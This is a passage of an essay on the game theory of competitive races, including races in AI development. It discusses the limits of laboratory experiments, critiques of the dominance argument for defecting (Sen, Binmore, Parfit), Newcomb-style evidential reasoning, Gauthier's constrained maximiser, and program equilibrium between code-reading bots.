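Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move in only 22 percent of cases and got expected payoffs right in 17 percent. Showing it the consequences of each choice, without changing the game, raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent.

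A stronger model would surely do better on that check, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Opus 5. Most of the seven are small models built to be fast and cheap, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. The experiment is better evidence that models differ than of how any current AI agent would behave in a real race.

### From the laboratory to firms and states

Economists have long worried that people in experiments may have too little at stake. Roth recalls that in 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman called answers to hypothetical questions "valueless" because people cannot know how they would react. Economists responded by paying participants, but a £2 prize is a poor substitute for control of an industry.

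Larger sums seem to change behaviour less than one might expect. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied a British television show in which two finalists secretly chose to split a jackpot or try to steal it. If only one stole, that finalist took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Jackpots ran from a few pounds to about £100,000, and 53 percent of the finalists chose to split. They split most often when the jackpot was small, but the rate levelled off at a little under half as the sums grew. The finalists were on television, though, and had talked to each other before choosing, so some were surely protecting their reputations.

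The people who run firms and states also know their business better than students know a game they have just learned. *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (Fréchette, 2015) reviewed studies that ran the same experiments with professionals and students. In most of them, researchers would have reached the same conclusions from either group.

A more worrying difference from experiments on individuals is that firms and states are groups. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed decades of experiments in which individuals or small groups played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups competed more. Group members trusted the other side less, and could encourage one another to be greedy by treating greed as loyalty to the group. If boards and cabinets behave in the same way, firms and states cooperate less than experiments on individuals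 suggest.

The exact percentages therefore should not be applied to real races. A 56 percent rate of Unsafe play, for example, is not an estimate of how often an AI company will cut corners. The effects of changing a rule are more likely to carry over, especially where there is a theoretical reason for them. Rivals who can react quickly probably cooperate more in industry too, and doubt about a threshold probably weakens restraint among governments as it does among students.

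The AI-race experiments are also a poor guide because their setbacks hit only the player who took the risk, and only if that player won or tied. The only risk a reckless player posed to a careful one was therefore losing the race. Milinski and colleagues came closer to testing a shared hazard, but their students could lose at most the €40 they had been given for the experiment.

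## The argument that defecting is rational, premise by premise

When a player cooperates in an experimental prisoner's dilemma, a defender of game theory can answer that the player made a mistake, or that the money did not capture everything the player cared about. Critics see another possibility, which is that something is wrong with the argument for defecting. In the running example, where T is 66, R is 60, P is 50 and S is 34, the argument goes like this:

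1. The payoffs contain everything each actor cares about.
2. Neither actor's choice affects the other's.
3. A rational actor never takes a dominated option.
4. Cooperating is dominated, so if A and B are rational, both defect.
5. The bad joint result, 50 each instead of 60, is no mark against the rationality of either.

Some philosophers deny that actors who reason alike choose independently. Others deny that dominance settles what actors should do if they can commit conditionally, or if they ask what the group should do. But someone who accepts that A and B should both defect can still doubt that real competitors have these payoffs, or suspect that something has gone wrong when both end up with 50.

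### What the payoffs leave out

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that people act only out of self-interest. He thought this was close enough to the truth in war and contract, though he did not believe it of people in general. Most of the races that interest game theorists fall under war or contract.

Sen (1977) replied to this tradition in *Rational Fools*, pointing out that Edgeworth had compared egoists only with utilitarians, who give everyone's happiness equal weight. Most people fall in between, with loyalties to a family, profession, firm or class. Sen also distinguished two ways of caring about others: sympathy, which means feeling worse because another person suffers, and commitment, which means acting against your own welfare because you think you ought to.

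A payoff table can easily include sympathy. Suppose A and B each add a quarter of the other's payoff to their own. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 74.5, slightly less than the 75 from mutual cooperation, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Commitment is harder to include. If A keeps a promise to hold back even though A would be better off breaking it, A's payoffs in the table can't both measure A's welfare and correctly predict A's choice.

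Economists often use a single ranking of outcomes to represent a person's interests, their choices and their idea of what should be done. A person with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". If people did whatever benefited them most in every exchange, they could hardly ask each other for directions. Sen imagined a stranger asking a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and look for valuables.

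Sen had already separated two problems of cooperation in a 1967 article on saving for future generations. The first is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each person prefers not to save whatever the others do, although all would vote for a rule that made everyone save, and that rule would have to be enforced. In the second, which Sen called the assurance game and which is also known as the stag hunt, each person is willing to save if the others will, so people need only be assured that the others will save.

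In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), Sen argued that people whose interests form a prisoner's dilemma would do better, by those same interests, if they all behaved as though they were in an assurance game. Suppose A and B each act as if mutual cooperation were the best result. If each trusts the other, both cooperate and get 60, although each could have had 66 by defecting while the other cooperated. The advantage depends on both behaving this way, since an actor who wrongly trusts a defector gets 34. Sen is still right that the ranking that describes what people do can differ from the one that describes what is good for them, and that a group may do better when the two differ.

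### Does defection follow by definition?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks none of this weakens the argument. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma "trivial" and asks why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious. If A would keep a promise to hold back, Binmore would say that the theorist had written down the wrong game.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes at length Binmore's procedure for assigning the correct payoffs. Binmore first asks what A would do if it knew that B had cooperated. If A would defect, he makes T larger than R. He then asks what A would do if it knew that B had defected. If A would defect again, he makes P larger than S. The payoffs only record these choices, so Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say that A defects because defecting has a higher payoff. Since A would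 defect in either case, a consistent A will also defect without knowing what B has done.

These definitions deal with Sen's objection because sympathy, commitment and honour have already influenced the choices before anyone assigns utilities to them. Sen had anticipated this reply, and called an earlier version of it a "robust piece of evasion". By these definitions, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility as long as their choices are consistent.

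Lehtinen agrees that players in a genuine prisoner's dilemma should defect, but denies that this is true by definition. A player in the game doesn't know what the other has chosen. Binmore needs a principle of rational choice to infer what the player will do without that knowledge from what the player would do with it, and people can violate such principles. In an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), 3 percent of players cooperated when they knew the other had defected and 16 percent when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, 37 percent cooperated. Some of those players would have defected whichever choice they had learned of. Binmore can call them inconsistent, and perhaps they were, but that is a criticism of their reasoning and doesn't follow from the definition of payoffs.

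A second difficulty is that actors can have preferences about things they never get to choose. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy would much rather she accepted, but his choices cannot reveal this because the decision is hers. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates.

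The difficulty affects the comparison that makes the game a dilemma. A's choices can reveal that it prefers T to R and P to S, because B's move is the same in each pair, but not that it prefers R to P, because A cannot move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation by itself. Choices made inside the race therefore cannot show that the racers are worse off for racing. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the vote for individual quotas by British Columbia's halibut licence holders, who were choosing between a race for everyone and restraint for everyone.

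### What the definition costs

If defecting is rational by definition in a prisoner's dilemma, the definition cannot show that any actual race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies that have always raced could equally well be in a stag hunt, where each does best to cooperate if the other does. Neither has ever faced a cooperating rival, so we have not seen whether it would exploit one.

No behaviour could count against the theory either. If one company slows down, it was by definition in some other game, and if it speeds up again, its payoffs must have changed. Sen calls this "a remarkably mute theory", which explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour.

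Binmore himself makes a similar complaint about other economists in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006). Some researchers explain generous play in experiments by adding a concern for others to the players' payoffs. He argues that with enough adjustable numbers they can fit such payoffs to any consistent behaviour, so the exercise is a tautology unless they also predict what people will do in new situations. By that standard, someone who explains a race as a prisoner's dilemma should be able to use the same payoffs to predict something else, such as how the competitors will vote on a binding rule or what they will do when a rival visibly slows down.

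A defender of the orthodox argument therefore has to choose what the payoffs represent. If they are profits, votes or military strength, the claim that a race is a prisoner's dilemma is informative and may be false. The claim that the competitors will defect is safe but uninformative if the payoffs are defined as whatever makes their choices consistent. People go wrong when they defend the argument with the second kind of payoff and then apply it to a real race as though they had measured the first.

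### Two standards for one outcome

Suppose that A and B have the payoffs of the running example and both defect. According to Tilley (1994), in *Accounting for the "Tragedy" in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game's tragedy is that fully informed and rational players are condemned to an outcome that both like less than another. If one of them had misread the payoffs, the loss would be a mistake that better information would have prevented.

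Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who ran many of the early experiments, thought that "rational" had two senses here. His Cold War essay *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the two prisoners as individually rational, because each does what is best for himself in the circumstances, but not collectively rational, because each would have been better off if both had stayed silent.

The two verdicts are compatible, just as it can be true both that each spectator at a football match sees better by standing and that all of them would be more comfortable if everyone sat. On this view, the orthodox argument is right that the bad result doesn't count against A's or B's rationality, but the result does count against what they did together.

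Rapoport went further and blamed the nuclear arms race on "the mistaken belief" that a rational choice is whatever seems to be in one's own interest. He argued that an agreement to disarm would recreate the dilemma, because each side would then have to choose between keeping its word and breaking it. Both sides had to be trusting and trustworthy. Trust alone would not remove the temptation to defect, while trustworthiness would be enough. But a trustworthy A acts on something the payoff table leaves out, which again raises Sen's question about what payoffs contain.

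Binmore rejects the idea that thinking about the group gives the individual a reason to cooperate. When he was a child, his mother would ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would silently answer that he was not everybody, and that his misbehaviour would not make anyone else misbehave. He thinks Spinoza and Kant made the same mistake as his mother. His argument has some force against Rapoport's stronger claim, because A cannot choose for B. It does not count against the collective standard, because that standard was never meant for deciding what A should do alone.

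### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit carefully examined whether the prisoner's dilemma counts against self-interest as a theory of rationality. The theory tells each person to do whatever will make their own life go best. It gives different people different aims, since A's aim is that A should do well and B's is that B should.

Such a theory could be self-defeating in two ways. It would be directly individually self-defeating if a person who successfully followed it achieved their own aim less well as a result. In the running example, the self-interest theory is not individually self-defeating, because A gets more by defecting whatever B does. But it is directly collectively self-defeating, because A and B get 50 when both follow it and would get 60 if neither did.

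Parfit conceded that this failure need not refute the self-interest theory. Each actor gains by its own defection and loses only by the other's, so each has served the aim the theory gives it as well as it could. A theory of individual rationality isn't meant as a code for groups, so it doesn't fail on its own terms when a group does badly by following it. Parfit thought the self-interest theory was false, but for other reasons.

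He also showed that anyone who accepts this defence has to let others use it. On a rival theory, it is rational to do whatever best achieves one's present aims. A person whose aims keep changing may follow that theory every day and achieve less of what they want on each day than if they had never followed it. A believer in self-interest who accepts the defence can't call this a decisive objection, because the person can reply, as A and B did, that on each day they did the best they could by that day's aims.

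Parfit argued that morality is different because it is meant to be a collective code. A moral theory can therefore be judged by what would happen if everyone followed it, and it fails on its own terms if the result would be bad. Under ordinary morality, parents should put their own children first. In the case of the two parents who could each have helped the other's child more than their own, both children do worse when both parents follow this rule. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising for such cases. Ideally, everyone would do what is best for all the children, and each parent ought to do so if they believe that enough others will.

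Many racers defend themselves in moral terms. A government that speeds up its weapons programme usually claims a duty to protect its citizens, and a company may claim it has to stay ahead because its rivals are less careful. Suppose the payoffs in the running example measure the safety of each country's citizens. If both governments do their duty as they see it, the citizens of both countries get 50 when they could have had 60. Neither government can answer that its theory applies only to individuals, because it has appealed to a duty it thinks every government has.

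Parfit's revised duty is still conditional. It requires a government to hold back if it believes its rival will too, even though defecting would bring its citizens 66. It doesn't require a government to hold back against a rival that is certain to race, since doing so would leave its citizens with 34. Budolfson's argument that morality, too, can be collectively self-defeating would weaken Parfit's contrast, but a government that relied on that argument would be admitting that its duty had failed the people it was meant to protect.

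### Explaining, recommending and excusing

People who call a racer's action rational may be explaining it, recommending it, or excusing it. Theorists have long kept the first two apart. Rapoport (1992), in *Game Theory Defined*, sharply distinguished normative theories, which deduce what a rational actor should do from a definition of rationality, from descriptive theories, which predict what people will do. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, notes that some economists want only to predict. For them, "rational" means little more than consistent with the theory and is not a recommendation.

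Explaining a racer's choice requires only the aims and beliefs the racer actually had, however strange. If a company's leaders want to be first and are sure that their rivals will not wait, that explains why they hurry. Such an explanation is less secure than it looks when the contest is new. According to Binmore, equilibrium predicts behaviour well when the problem is fairly simple, the incentives are adequate and people have plenty of time to learn by trial and error. Unlike trading firms, leaders who expect to build superintelligence only once have not had that time, and they may be copying unsuitable habits from other kinds of competition.

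Recommending a choice takes more than explaining it, because it can be bad advice to act on a false belief. An adviser who thinks a leader has badly underestimated the risk of disaster can explain the leader's choice and still urge the leader to seek an agreement. The adviser also has to consider every option the leader has. Dominance shows only that pressing ahead beats holding back. The leader could also press ahead while campaigning for a rule that would bind everyone, and the table has no row for that option.

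A racer's own payoffs cannot show that its defection is excusable, because blame also depends on what the choice did to others. A burglar who correctly judges that a house is empty has chosen well by his own aims, and nobody thinks this excuses him. When A defects against a cooperator, A gains 6 and B loses 26. When A defects against a defector, A avoids a loss of 16 and B loses 16. The dominance argument does not distinguish between these cases, but most people would see the first as greed and the second as something close to self-defence.

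The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway is also weaker than it sounds. Even if B will race whatever A does, B gets 66 when A holds back and 50 when A races, so A's choice still affects B. When everyone shares the hazard, A's choice may also affect people outside the race. The table omits their losses, and they are usually the people racers offer the excuse to.

The excuse is sometimes good, because an actor that holds back alone gives up 16 points to a rival that is exploiting it, and few moral views demand this for its own sake. But to escape blame this way, the actor must have been ready to cooperate if the other did, and it must not have helped block the rules that would have made cooperation safe. The fact that defecting was its dominant choice may explain why it raced, but doesn't show that it met either condition.

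### When talk of a race helps to start one

Saying that a race is inevitable can help cause it. If officials and executives keep repeating that rivals will race whatever happens, everyone becomes less confident that rivals would return restraint. This does the most damage to competitors who are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma racing is already each actor's best response. In the stag hunt where an actor must be at least 53 percent sure that its rival will hold back, speeches about an unstoppable race might lower its confidence from 60 percent to 45. It should then race, which gives its rival good evidence that the speeches were true.

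Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one, which could arise even if no race was under way. Such talk might crowd out discussion of safety and shared benefits, and might start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race with China to superintelligence went beyond the evidence of what China was doing, and could help cause such a race.

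History offers some support. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield describes two groups of clever, well-meaning people who were convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build one. In the late 1950s, American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had four intercontinental missiles. The United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built more than that.

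Belfield chose these cases as warnings, so they cannot show how often people imagine a race that isn't there. It is also hard to know what the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had built less. And a warning about a rival may be true, in which case withholding it would not help. Still, someone who claims that a rival will race regardless should have evidence about that rival's plans, because a payoff table cannot provide it and the claim itself may change those plans.

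### Changing the game

Defenders of the orthodox argument agree that mutual defection is a bad result, but they would fix it by changing the incentives. They see no point in blaming A and B for responding to those incentives, or in redefining rationality to get a nicer answer. A fine of 20 points for defecting would lower T to 46 and P to 30. Cooperating would then be dominant, and neither actor would ever be fined.

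Binmore argues that rule-makers should assume, as Hobbes and Hume did, that knaves will eventually find any loophole and that others will learn from them. The American tax authority audits returns on this assumption. He also traces apparent generosity to incentives. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger had the Orma, an East African people, play a public goods game, they contributed freely. Her assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for projects such as schools. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to these collections, but the experiment had no penalties. On Binmore's reading, the Orma brought to the experiment a habit from village life, where they had long ago changed the rules of the game so that contributing made sense.

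Parfit called solutions of this kind political, because they change people's situation. What he called psychological solutions change the people themselves, for example by making them more trustworthy, more altruistic or more reluctant to profit from the restraint of others. Sen's committed actors have already changed in this way. The two kinds of solution can support each other, since few rules survive if everyone obeys them only when watched.

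Getting the new rules adopted can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B are both racing, for 50 each, and a binding rule would give them 60 each. Each can campaign for the rule, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the chance of getting the rule by 15 percentage points. That extra chance is worth only 1.5 to each of them, so neither will campaign, although both would gain 1 if both did. But if one actor's campaign would raise the chance by more than 20 points, that actor gains by campaigning, whatever the other does. Silence is then its dominated option, so a company or government with that much influence cannot use the dominance argument to explain why it stayed silent.

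## Correlated choices and conditional commitments

The argument for defecting assumes that neither actor's choice affects the other's. That leaves two ways A and B might rationally cooperate in a single play, without a fine or sympathy between them. They may think so much alike that each one's choice is evidence of the other's. Or each may be able to make a commitment, visible to the other, to cooperate only with actors that have made the same commitment.

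### Evidence and causes

Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability m, whichever choice that is. A should then expect a payoff of 60m + 34(1 − m) from cooperating and 50m + 66(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 42m > 32, or when m is above about 0.76. If m is 0.9, the expected payoff is 57.4 from cooperating and 51.6 from defecting.

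A used evidential decision theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. A can't influence B, so a causal theorist gives B's cooperation the same probability q in both calculations, and defecting has the higher expected payoff by 16 − 10q, as it did at the start. The two theories agree about most decisions, since an act is usually evidence of an outcome only because it causes that outcome. They disagree when something else connects the act and the outcome, such as a shared way of thinking.

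The evidential argument supports cooperating only if B is much more likely to cooperate when A does than when A defects. A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee this. If 95 percent of the firms in an industry race, two firms picked at random will make the same choice about 90 percent of the time, yet a firm that holds back should still expect to meet a racer. If B's chance of cooperating is 90 percent when A cooperates, it must be below 46 percent when A defects for the argument to support cooperating. If it is below 62 percent when A cooperates, A should defect even if B is certain to defect when A does.

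The argument weakens only slightly as the number of actors grows. In the public goods game with ten actors, where contributions triple, an evidential reasoner should contribute if each of the others matches its choice with a probability above 0.63. With a thousand actors, the threshold rises only to 0.67. Each contributor then gets back almost none of its own contribution, but its choice is evidence about what 999 others will do.

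### Two boxes and two prisoners

Philosophers know the disagreement best from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, whatever the opaque one holds. But because the predictor is reliable, players who take only the opaque box usually leave with far more money than players who take both.

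In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner chooses whether to take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. A prisoner gets $1,001,000 if only he takes the $1,000 (T), $1,000,000 if neither does (R), $1,000 if both do (P), and nothing if only the other does (S).

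The prisoner's dilemma has no apparent predictor, but Lewis argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't need one. The prediction can come before or after the choice, so long as the player can't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, because the problem needs only some process whose result would be good evidence of what the player will do. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what the replica does. The easiest replica to find is another person, such as the other prisoner.

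That person may be a poor replica. With Lewis's payoffs, evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand once the average reliability of the match exceeds 0.5005. The general threshold is

(T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)],

which is low in his example because a thousand dollars is so little beside a million. In the running example it is 32/42.

Lewis himself would defect no matter how alike the two prisoners were, because the other prisoner's choice would be the same whatever he did. He wanted to stop people from dismissing Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

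Causal theorists can argue for defecting with a thought experiment in which B has sealed its choice in an envelope and a friend of A's has read it. Whatever B chose, the friend would want A to defect. A knows this, and it seems odd for A to ignore advice it knows the friend would give. Evidential theorists reply that pairs of like-minded players who cooperate get about 60 each, while those who defect get about 50. Causal theorists answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners and that any of them could have had 66 by defecting.

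Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own argument. If someone has an exact double in another part of the universe and throws a stone, the double throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for ensuring that something gets done. This is persuasive for an exact double but much less so for a partner who matches 80 percent of the time, since A's choice then guarantees nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both theories still have committed supporters.

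José Luis Bermúdez denied in 2013 that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same. Someone who trusts Newcomb's predictor takes only two outcomes seriously, a million from one box or a thousand from two. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma has to take all four seriously, including those in which one player exploits the other. If A is certain that B will match its choice, A sees only a choice between 60 and 50, with no temptation payoff, and that isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The objection works well against perfect replicas, but Lewis doesn't need perfect ones. If m is 0.8, one actor exploits the other in a fifth of cases, so all four outcomes are possible, and the two theories still lead to opposite choices. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, takes the middle position that some but not all prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems.

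### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that B should match A because rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. The argument first appeared in a magazine column in June 1983. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reason determines what to do in a symmetrical game, it must determine the same choice for everyone, so rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

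Superrational players don't always hold back. In the variant of the running example where T is 100, they would randomise, because this gives each of them a slightly higher expected payoff than cooperating with certainty.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, with money from *Scientific American*. Each sent him one letter, C or D, which counted as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them they were all about equally bright and asked them not to consult anyone.

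Fourteen players defected and got $43 each. One of them was Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, who defected without hesitation. The six cooperators got $15 each, and any one of them would have got $39 by defecting. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One didn't want to "go on record in an international journal as a defector", and another had tossed a coin.

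The trial suggests that anyone who relies on superrationality in real life will lose money, but it doesn't refute an argument about ideal reasoners. However, even if all ideal reasoners reach the same answer, it doesn't follow that the answer is to cooperate. If the dominance argument is sound, all rational players will follow it and match one another at 50 each. Hofstadter's player picks the answer that would be best if everyone gave it, but knowing that everyone will reach the same answer doesn't let a player choose which answer that is, just as a student dividing 507 by 13 can't choose the quotient.

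Similarity between players can also make them doubt one another. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, imagined twenty former classmates, each sitting alone in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. This is a stag hunt, and refraining is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89 percent likely to refrain. A player who has slight doubts about refraining and believes that the others are just like her has to conclude that they all have doubts too. Hofstadter thought that a group of "amiable slowpokes" might do better at this game than a group of logicians.

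### How alike are rivals?

Racing firms and states are poor replicas of one another. If they disagree about the risk of disaster, the same reasoning can lead them to different choices. A leader and a laggard also have different payoffs, and theorists have no agreed way to extend superrationality to asymmetric games. A firm that wants to be first whatever the consequences has no reason to ask what everyone should do.

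Rivals often behave alike, but usually for reasons that don't support the evidential argument. People in the AI race experiment who answered Unsafe with Unsafe were reacting to a move they had seen, which is ordinary cause and effect. Rivals may also act alike because the same investors are pressing both to hurry, but a board that already knows how hard the investors are pressing learns little more about its rival from its own vote. Even real twins offer only weak support. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they cooperate with each other more than strangers do, but nobody seems to think they follow Lewis's or Hofstadter's reasoning.

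Copies of a computer program are much better replicas. When Pham and colleagues had each language model race against itself, the two players shared a way of deciding. Two companies that let the same model choose their pace might therefore have a high m, unless they gave it different instructions. In that experiment, different instructions changed a model's choices a lot.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

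The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be rational without any such correlation. His argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts with the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to make agreements and to break them whenever doing so benefits him. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out the argument step by step.

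Gauthier calls someone like the Foole a straightforward maximiser. In the running example, such a person always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If nobody can tell the two types apart, the Foole does better. If everyone's character is visible, nobody will cooperate with the Foole, so he never gets 66. He gets 50 from everyone, while constrained maximisers get 60 from each other and 50 from people like him.

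People are neither opaque nor transparent. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one misjudges him and is exploited. Everyone can count on 50. A constrained maximiser gains 10 when she finds a partner and loses 16 when she is exploited, so she expects

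50 + 10rp − 16(1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gains 16 whenever he fools someone, so he expects

50 + 16rq.

The constrained disposition pays if 10rp is greater than 16q, or

p/q > 1.6/r.

To turn this into a standard for reading people, suppose a constrained maximiser judges anyone's disposition correctly with probability a. Two of them then cooperate with probability a², and a straightforward maximiser, who defects anyway, fools one with probability 1 − a. (Sometimes only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, but with these payoffs the resulting gains and losses cancel out.)

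| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 90% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 80% |
| Nearly all | 1.6 | 70% |

The disposition is therefore hardest to justify where it is rare. A lone constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose, so a population of Fooles can stay as it is, much as hunters can stay stuck chasing rabbits. Gauthier concludes that people have good reason to improve their ability to judge one another's sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that firms and states may be more transparent than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

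Gauthier adds that a constrained maximiser cooperates only when the result would be nearly fair, because someone known to accept any improvement on a payoff of 50 would be offered 51. This condition is sensible, but it means that people can also fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair, as Alchian and Williams did in 1950.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a similar idea without fixed characters. Their players believe that the other player may detect a decision to defect, for instance by sensing their guilt. Suppose B intends to cooperate, but if A decides to defect, B will notice with probability α and defect too. Defecting is then worth 66 − 16α to A, which is less than the 60 from cooperating if α is above 0.375. The grim trigger needed a discount factor of the same size, since in both cases the threat of ending up at 50 has to outweigh a gain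 of 6. Capraro and Halpern show that this assumption reproduces many of the patterns in how people play such games. Their players still reason causally, because they think their choice may affect the other player's.

### A useful disposition and an irrational act

Many critics accept Gauthier's calculation and agree that it may well be worth becoming a constrained maximiser, but they deny that this makes cooperating rational. Once B has decided to trust A, A can get 66 by defecting and only 60 by cooperating. Parfit describes a man whose children an armed robber threatens to shoot unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is not, and the critics say the same of A's cooperation.

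Gauthier argued in 1986 that we should judge dispositions before choices. If a disposition serves a person's aims better than any alternative, the choices that express it are rational, even those that look bad for those aims on their own. This view is harder to accept for threats. A disposition to retaliate with nuclear weapons might be the best one to have because it deters attack, but it is hard to believe that retaliating would be rational once deterrence had failed.

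In 1994 Gauthier changed the test so that carrying out a plan is rational if it leaves the person better off than if they had never adopted the plan. A, who promised to cooperate and was trusted, gets 60 by keeping the promise and would have got 50 without making it, so under this test A should keep it. A state whose deterrent threat has failed should not retaliate, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

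Edward McClennen reached a similar view by studying plans. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he defended "resolute" choosers, who adopt the best plan available and then follow it, even when they would choose differently if starting afresh. People who can't do this must either forgo the gains or sacrifice something to bind themselves. If an enforceable contract takes 3 points from each of A and B, ordinary maximisers can reach 57 each, while two resolute choosers who know each other to be resolute get 60 each. McClennen asks how the maximisers can be more rational if they end up with less by their own measure.

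The critics reply that they never denied the value of being resolute. Their point is that A still gets 6 more by defecting after B has trusted it, whatever A planned earlier. The dispute is over whether rationality applies to individual acts or to whole plans, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept. A company can partly avoid the problem by writing the disposition into its rules and giving nobody the power to reconsider. A computer program can avoid it more fully, because it has no later point at which to reconsider.

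### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. The program he proposes for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they are not. If both players submit it, each gets 60. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 50. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

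Tennenholtz proves more generally that players in any such game can use similar means to sustain any payoffs their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to. In a ten-player game, nine identical programs detect a tenth that differs and punish its owner. The folk theorem gives a similar result for patient players in a repeated game, but here the punishment comes in the same round.

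None of this refutes the dominance argument, because the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If A submits a different program, B's program makes a different move, so A's choice affects what B does. In this new game, always defecting is no longer dominant. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, however, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

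Cooperation that depends on matching texts is also fragile, since one extra space is enough to make two programs defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note that two researchers published the idea in the 1980s, one as a BASIC program and the other as a formula in the theory of computation. Because their texts differed, the two versions would have defected against each other.

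### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because if the opponent is going to defect, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95 percent guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. In fact both cooperate. The reason is a result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, and the argument is short:

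1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. A proof of X would include a proof that each program's opponent cooperates, and each program cooperates if such a proof exists. So anyone who reads the code can prove that if X has a proof, then X is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.
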